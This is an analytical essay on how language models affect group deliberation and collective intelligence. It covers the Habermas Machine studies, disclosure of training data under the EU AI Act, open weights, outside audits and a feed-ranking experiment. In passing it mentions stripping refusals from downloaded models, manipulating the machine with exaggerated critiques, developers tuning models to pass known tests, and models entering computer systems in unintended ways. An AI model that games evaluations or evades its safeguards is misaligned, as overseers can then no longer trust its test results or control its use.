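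The researchers also estimated how much minority views counted in the machine's group statements. They used software to convert each text into a list of numbers and placed it on a line from "agree" to "disagree". They then calculated which mixture of the majority's and minority's positions best matched the group statement's place on the line. Minorities averaged 29% of a group. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their size, and rose to 0.36 in the revised ones.

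So the critiques pulled the statement towards the minority by more than the minority's size alone would justify. The measure is limited, because a statement can be closer to the minority's side without containing the argument the minority cares about most. Opinions still shifted more often towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

Finally, the team recruited 200 people who matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and social position. They met online for three weekly sessions of an hour in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions in small groups. The researchers call this a virtual citizens' assembly, although it left out the expert testimony on which such assemblies normally rely. Agreement rose as before. Different groups also tended to move in the same direction on five questions:

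| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Views on Brexit did not change. Separate groups moved in the same direction, which could mean that the model was steering them. The researchers found no statistically significant link between the lean of the statements and the direction in which each group moved (p = 0.15), but the estimate was positive and too imprecise to rule out some steering. The shifts on national pride, the minimum wage and net zero were only marginally significant, in an analysis the team describes as exploratory.

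### Is agreement the right aim?

Critics object to the goal as well as the method. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, reports Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views by communicating. Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the Habermas Machine is based on a misreading of Habermas. For Habermas, people must be open to agreement when they argue, but they needn't reach it, and any result stays open to challenge. In Palomo Hernández's view, when a machine exists to produce agreements, an honest stalemate counts as a failure.

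The designers reply that common ground can include a clear account of what divides people. A statement might read "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", and people might endorse it because the process was fair. This only partly answers the objection, because the machine selects statements by predicted approval. A description of the conflict reaches the group only if members are predicted to prefer it to a pleasant compromise.

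Palomo Hernández also overstates how much the procedure depends on agreement. The election always returns a winner, even if its support is weak, and members can keep their original opinions. A false consensus could start afterwards, for example if an official reads the winning text without the ratings and takes it for the will of everyone. Bakker and colleagues warned of this themselves in 2022.

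As with Polis, agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. The machine does not check facts, so five misinformed people can converge on a misinformed statement.

### Who makes the design choices?

The participants did not choose what to discuss. The 2022 team wrote 152 sample questions, had a model generate thousands more, and removed any that seemed likely to provoke extremist or discriminatory replies. Palomo Hernández objects that a democratic public should control its own agenda, and notes that the samples matter a lot. One was about whether horoscopes are good for people, and another was about whether to "further" increase corporate taxes, a wording that suggests they have already gone up. He grants that question-writing is not part of the machine itself and that groups could bring their own topics.

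He also objects that a company with an interest in how the public sees AI decided what counts as fair, and that the process has no place for parties, unions or other organizations that connect citizens to government. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, argue more generally that presenting technology as the fix for democracy's problems takes the politics out of them. Spang and Coeckelbergh, in *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, raise the narrower problem that some people have more at stake than others. This is pressing because the ranked election gives a tenant facing eviction and a neighbor with a mild preference one ranking each.

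In 2026 Tessler and colleagues answered that the voting rule is at least visible, and that a community could replace it with one that favors minorities. That control is worth having, but in the only published test, in 2022, changing the formula had no reliable effect. The drafting and the predictions may matter more than the vote count, and both are harder to inspect. If the reward model handles some people's English less well than others', it will predict their rankings wrongly and the election will count the wrong votes. The designers suggest letting people see and correct their predicted rankings.

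### Deliberation without conversation

Group members write, rank and criticize alone, without speaking to each other. Palomo Hernández argues that they therefore don't deliberate at all, because nobody has to defend a reason to anyone. The designers compare this process to a mediator meeting each party in private. It protects people from social pressure, and in surveys participants almost never reported feeling pushed towards a view. But the designers accept that it may lose the trust and empathy that people build face to face, and that a policy might need this trust to survive after the meeting ends.

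Software can also support a conversation without writing its conclusions. Alice Siu, another co-author of Burton's article, has worked on a Stanford University platform for online deliberation. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes how the platform runs video discussions among eight to ten people, manages the queue of speakers, prompts quiet members and intervenes when someone is uncivil. In a 2023 study by Siu and colleagues, which Tessler and colleagues summarize, participants rated discussions run by the platform as highly as those run by human moderators on several measures, including whether the group had considered opposing arguments. Automation can therefore coexist with direct discussion, although participants on this platform must still do the harder job of agreeing on a text themselves.

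### From five people to a thousand

The main argument for the machine is that it scales, yet no group in the 2024 study had more than five people contributing opinions. A newer model could process a thousand opinions at once, but Tessler and colleagues worry that its statement would be short and bland or include opinions nobody held, and that people could not easily check it.

They propose working in stages, from small groups to groups of groups. A town would divide 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would find a common statement for each table. It would then group the tables into clusters of ten and look for common ground among the ten statements in each cluster, and finally do the same across the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level and see at which level their point had been left out.

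A point might be lost quite easily. Imagine that 10% of residents share an objection and that each table has one of them. If every table's statement followed its majority, the objection would disappear in the first round, before the tables had shared their views. Uneven seating could instead let a minority view win. A view with six supporters at six tables in each of six clusters would win at every level, with only 216 supporters in the town. The Habermas Machine doesn't simply follow majorities, and the extra weight it gives minorities might prevent such results. An experiment could measure whether that weight survives three rounds of summarizing, but the 2026 paper reports no trial. The paper also doesn't say who would rank and criticize statements on a table's behalf.

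Other co-authors of Burton's article have already involved more people by asking less of each person. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues had about 1,000 Americans use Polis to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the principles that won broad support. The model showed less social bias than a comparison model and did as well on language and mathematics tests. This is evidence that the public can help write a model's rules without making it less capable. However, participants voted on short statements and did not have to agree on a text together.

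It is also unclear how the Habermas Machine would perform when the outcome matters. Participants had little reason to misstate their opinions, since no law or budget depended on the result. In a real negotiation, someone who learned how the machine weighs critiques could exaggerate an objection to move the revised text closer to their own position. Tessler and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with whether people would trust the machine in a political dispute. They call for researchers to attack the system deliberately before anyone relies on it.

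## Proposals for disclosure, outside audits and tests in groups

Burton and his co-authors addressed developers and policymakers as well as researchers. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, they called on developers to disclose the sources of their training data and suggested external audits and monitoring. The Lamarr Institute adds a recommendation to prioritize diversity in development and training so that models represent more people.

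Some governments and companies now take similar measures, but for other reasons. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, the month before the article came out. The US agreement on audits is mostly about security.

### What a list of training data can reveal

A list of sources shows whose writing a model learned from. If most of its training text on immigration came from English-language news sites and one large forum, researchers testing its summaries would know which groups' views might be missing.

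Lists from several developers would also show how much their data overlap, which matters to a group whose members use different models and hope to get independent advice. Suppose five models make errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ. Averaging their answers leaves a fraction ρ + (1 − ρ)/5 of a single model's error variance. This fraction is 20% if the errors are independent but 68% if the correlation is 0.6, in which case averaging the five models reduces error variance only about as much as averaging one and a half independent ones.

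Shared sources are a reason to suspect such a correlation, but researchers can only measure it by asking the models the same questions. A list of sources also doesn't show how feedback from human raters later changed the model, or how people use its answers.

The AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), they must name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of domains by volume of scraped content. Small companies can list fewer. Fines for non-compliance can reach 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

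Copyright holders are the main intended readers, but the Commission also wants companies that build on a model to be able to assess the diversity of its data, and researchers to be able to study its limitations. These last two aims come close to the article's concern. But the Commission also wanted to protect trade secrets, so the template doesn't require the exact mix of sources, which anyone would need to know whose views dominate a model. Two developers could list the same forum when one took 1% of its text from there and the other took 30%.

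Companies have disclosed even less than the template requires. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, which grades the summaries, had found 39 when enforcement began in August 2026. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that none named the specific websites the company had crawled. Most companies said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version. By early December the lab had found 80 summaries, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*, which also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which the lab could find none.

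### Open weights

A developer can release a model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, without saying anything about its data. AIAL's grades show how little the two have to do with each other:

| Model | Weights available to download | Transparency of data summary | Usefulness of data summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | Yes | A | A+ |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | Yes | C+ | C |
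| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | Yes | D+ | D+ |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | Yes | None found | None found |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | No | C+ | D+ |

The Commission is right not to exempt open-source models from the summary. Nobody can tell from a model's weights which communities wrote its training text. Having the weights does let researchers repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, or retrain it and see whether its answers become more varied.

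The main objection to open weights is misuse. A developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded, and anyone with some skill can train away its refusals, then use it for a cyberattack or to flood a public consultation with comments from invented citizens. Defenders of open release reply that the risk should be measured against what such a person could already do with other tools. This is a good reply when a model is no more capable than those already available, but not when it is the first to offer a dangerous ability.

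The institutes report a call to disclose technical details and data sources, not to release weights, so the objection has much less force here. A list of websites doesn't give an attacker a working model. It might help someone plant false text on sites that a developer is likely to scrape again, but the biggest sites are easy to guess without it.

### Outside audits

An auditor can examine things that a company won't publish, such as its instructions to raters, its internal tests and its records of how people use the product. That could reveal whether raters rewarded flattery, or whether an update made a model's answers to political questions more uniform. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes, and recommends continuous automated monitoring alongside periodic reviews.

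Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to outside audits in an accord they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the rest (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

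The risks named in the accord are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways. They do not include effects on group judgment. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, so would have little reason to look for false consensus unless the company already had a control for it.

Brundage and colleagues propose broader audits that cover four categories of risk. One category is "emergent social phenomena", for which they give addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm as examples. Both examples concern individuals, but homogenization would also fit the category. However, their auditors would compare a company's conduct with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practices, so someone would have to write a standard for effects on groups before auditors could assess them.

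European law comes closest, because the AI Act gives developers of the most advanced models extra duties to assess and reduce "systemic risk", which it defines to include foreseeable negative effects on "the society as a whole". A serious loss of diversity in public opinion could fall under this definition, though the definition doesn't specify how to measure it. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, criticize the definition for largely ignoring how risks spread unpredictably through connected systems.

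The main objection to audits is that a company hires and pays the people who judge it. An auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards:

- auditors disclose their financial ties to the companies
- standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor
- people wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry, in either direction
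- a separate body audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation

They also want research into ways of paying auditors that would make the auditors less dependent on the companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would let government-accredited verifiers assist with examinations, but only the government could impose binding consequences (ARI, 2026). This seems the stronger proposal because a lenient private auditor would not make the final decision. The deadlines the six companies accepted include none of these safeguards.

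The Lamarr Institute's third recommendation, diversity in development and training, would change a model as well as reveal something about it. A developer could recruit raters from more countries and political camps, or let the public write some of the rules, as Huang, Siddarth and colleagues did with 1,000 Americans. To learn whether this helps groups, the developer could train two copies of a model on ratings from different panels and compare outcomes for groups using each copy. The EU summaries, the US accord and the release of model weights don't require anyone to do this.

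### The ranking experiment as a model for tests

Documents and inspections provide only inconclusive evidence of how a model will affect a group. The article's abstract ends by calling for closer study of how language models affect people's ability to tackle complex problems together. It doesn't specify a method, but an experiment Burton had already begun with social media feeds could serve as a template.

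Burton announced this study in his Knight Institute essay. It appeared in April 2026 as *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*. The detailed results below come from a conference version by Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024).

In May 2023, 500 Americans, recruited as half liberals and half conservatives, voted on 72 short posts about the six topics. Three topics were forecasts, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record, and three were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. People upvoted 57% of the posts that agreed with their existing belief and 24% of those that didn't. They also voted more often on toxic posts.

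Another 1,000 people then rated their beliefs from 0 to 100 before and after seeing three posts on each topic. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five ways of choosing the posts: the four that Burton had planned, plus personalized engagement. Personalized engagement picked the posts with the most upvotes from the reader's own political camp, while plain engagement counted all votes, up or down. Bridging-based ranking picked the posts with the most even ratio of liberal to conservative upvotes, and intelligence-based ranking used the metric from Burton's pilot.

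The participants never met; the team simulated groups by drawing 10,000 samples of 100 people from those who had seen each kind of feed. It measured whether the spread of beliefs in a group shrank on matters of opinion and whether the error fell on forecasts. It then calculated how often a random group from one kind of feed did better than a random group from another, where 50% means no difference.

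| Compared with | Bridging-based: more consensus | Intelligence-based: more accurate group average | Intelligence-based: more accurate individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Personalized engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| The other alternative | 33% | 57% | 59% |

Personalized engagement, the feed most like those on real platforms, did worst on both consensus and accuracy. Yet its readers rated their posts as more insightful than readers of any other feed did, so a company that chose a feed by user satisfaction would have picked this one.

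The results for Burton's alternatives are weaker. Bridging-based ranking produced more consensus than personalized engagement ranking but less than random posts. Intelligence-based ranking did clearly worse than plain engagement ranking, though readers shown the latter found their posts the least civil and most emotional. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* reports that the intelligence algorithm beat "engagement-based ranking" on accuracy, but it beat only the personalized kind. The harm may come from showing people what their own side likes rather than from counting votes.

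The team set a low bar in advance, calling a hypothesis partially supported if its ranking beat even one of the four others more than 51% of the time. The effects also varied a great deal between topics, and there were only three forecasts. Averaging over 100 people removes most personal variation, so tiny shifts can look large. If individual changes in belief have a standard deviation of 20 points, the averages of samples of 100, drawn from a pool of 200 people, have a standard deviation of only about 1.4 points, and a one-point difference between two feeds would look like a fairly large effect. The team rightly avoided ordinary significance tests on the simulated groups, since drawing more groups would make any difference look significant, but it remains unclear how much of the pattern is chance.

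Bridging-based ranking might also do better with a different formula. The experiment's formula rewards balance regardless of popularity, so a post with five upvotes from each camp outranks a post with 150 from one camp and 180 from the other.

### Adapting the test to language models

The design is cheap, needs no cooperation from a platform, and would work equally well with a chatbot in place of the feed. *DeliberationBench*, the 2026 experiment in which Hewitt and colleagues had people chat with a model about policy proposals, came close to this design. But it couldn't measure accuracy, and its participants, like Burton's, never talked to each other.

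The Habermas Machine experiments used real groups but measured agreement, not accuracy. A fuller test would combine the two designs. Groups would forecast events that resolve within weeks, and researchers would randomly assign each group to use one model, several different models or none. Members would answer alone, consult any models they were assigned, talk to each other and answer again. Recording answers at each step would show whether a loss of diversity came from the model or the conversation. Comparing groups with one model to groups with several would show whether using different models preserves diversity of judgment, or whether the models' errors are too similar for that.

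A developer could run such a test before releasing a major update, and an outside auditor could repeat it with new questions so that the developer couldn't pass by tuning the model to the old ones.

### The 2025 workshop and the case for regulation

Burton took up policy more directly in August 2025, when he and three colleagues held a half-day workshop in San Diego. The program, ACM Collective Intelligence's *Collective Intelligence × Tech Policy* (2025), criticizes technology policy for often assuming simple, top-down cause and effect. Burton's session covered nonlinearity, precautionary principles and "multi-instrumentalism", the use of several policy instruments at once. Participants then drafted recommendations on AI safety, content moderation and interoperability (the ability of different services to work together).

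A system is nonlinear when its effects are out of proportion to their causes. Kolt and colleagues explain how this can justify precaution, meaning action before the evidence of harm is conclusive. Critics object that precaution sacrifices the benefits of new technology and fails a cost-benefit test. Kolt and colleagues answer that when harm multiplies, so does the damage from delay, while the expense of acting early often grows only by addition. If a harm doubles every month, a five-month delay makes it 32 times as large, while a safeguard with a fixed monthly cost would cost only five times as much over five months as over one.

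It's uncertain whether the risks to collective intelligence grow in this way. Kolt and colleagues describe a possible loop in which text from today's models enters the training data of later ones and their errors compound. But *DeliberationBench* found no narrowing of opinion after one chat, and the losses at Stack Overflow were concentrated in questions the site had largely answered already. This evidence supports modest precautions, such as disclosure and regular testing, more than restrictions on what people may use. Combining several instruments also makes sense, because auditors can use a data summary to decide where to look and a group test to check whether a suspected problem is real.

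Burton's team goes further on social media, where it thinks regulation may be necessary because platforms may reject other ways of ranking that threaten their business, the University of Copenhagen reports. Burton's co-author Philipp Lorenz-Spreen told the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that a better algorithm has little value if users just leave the platform. The results of a much larger field test are somewhat reassuring. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on three platforms for six months around the 2024 US election. On average, the five alternative algorithms reduced affective polarization (hostility between political camps), and according to the paper's subtitle, they did so "without Sacrificing Engagement".

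If that holds more widely, companies have less to fear from regulation than they might think, but lawmakers would still have to decide what to require. Burton's experiment doesn't support a law imposing intelligence-based or bridging-based ranking, since each performed worse than at least one simpler method. It better supports requiring platforms to let outside researchers test their feeds, and to measure what users come to believe as well as what they enjoy.
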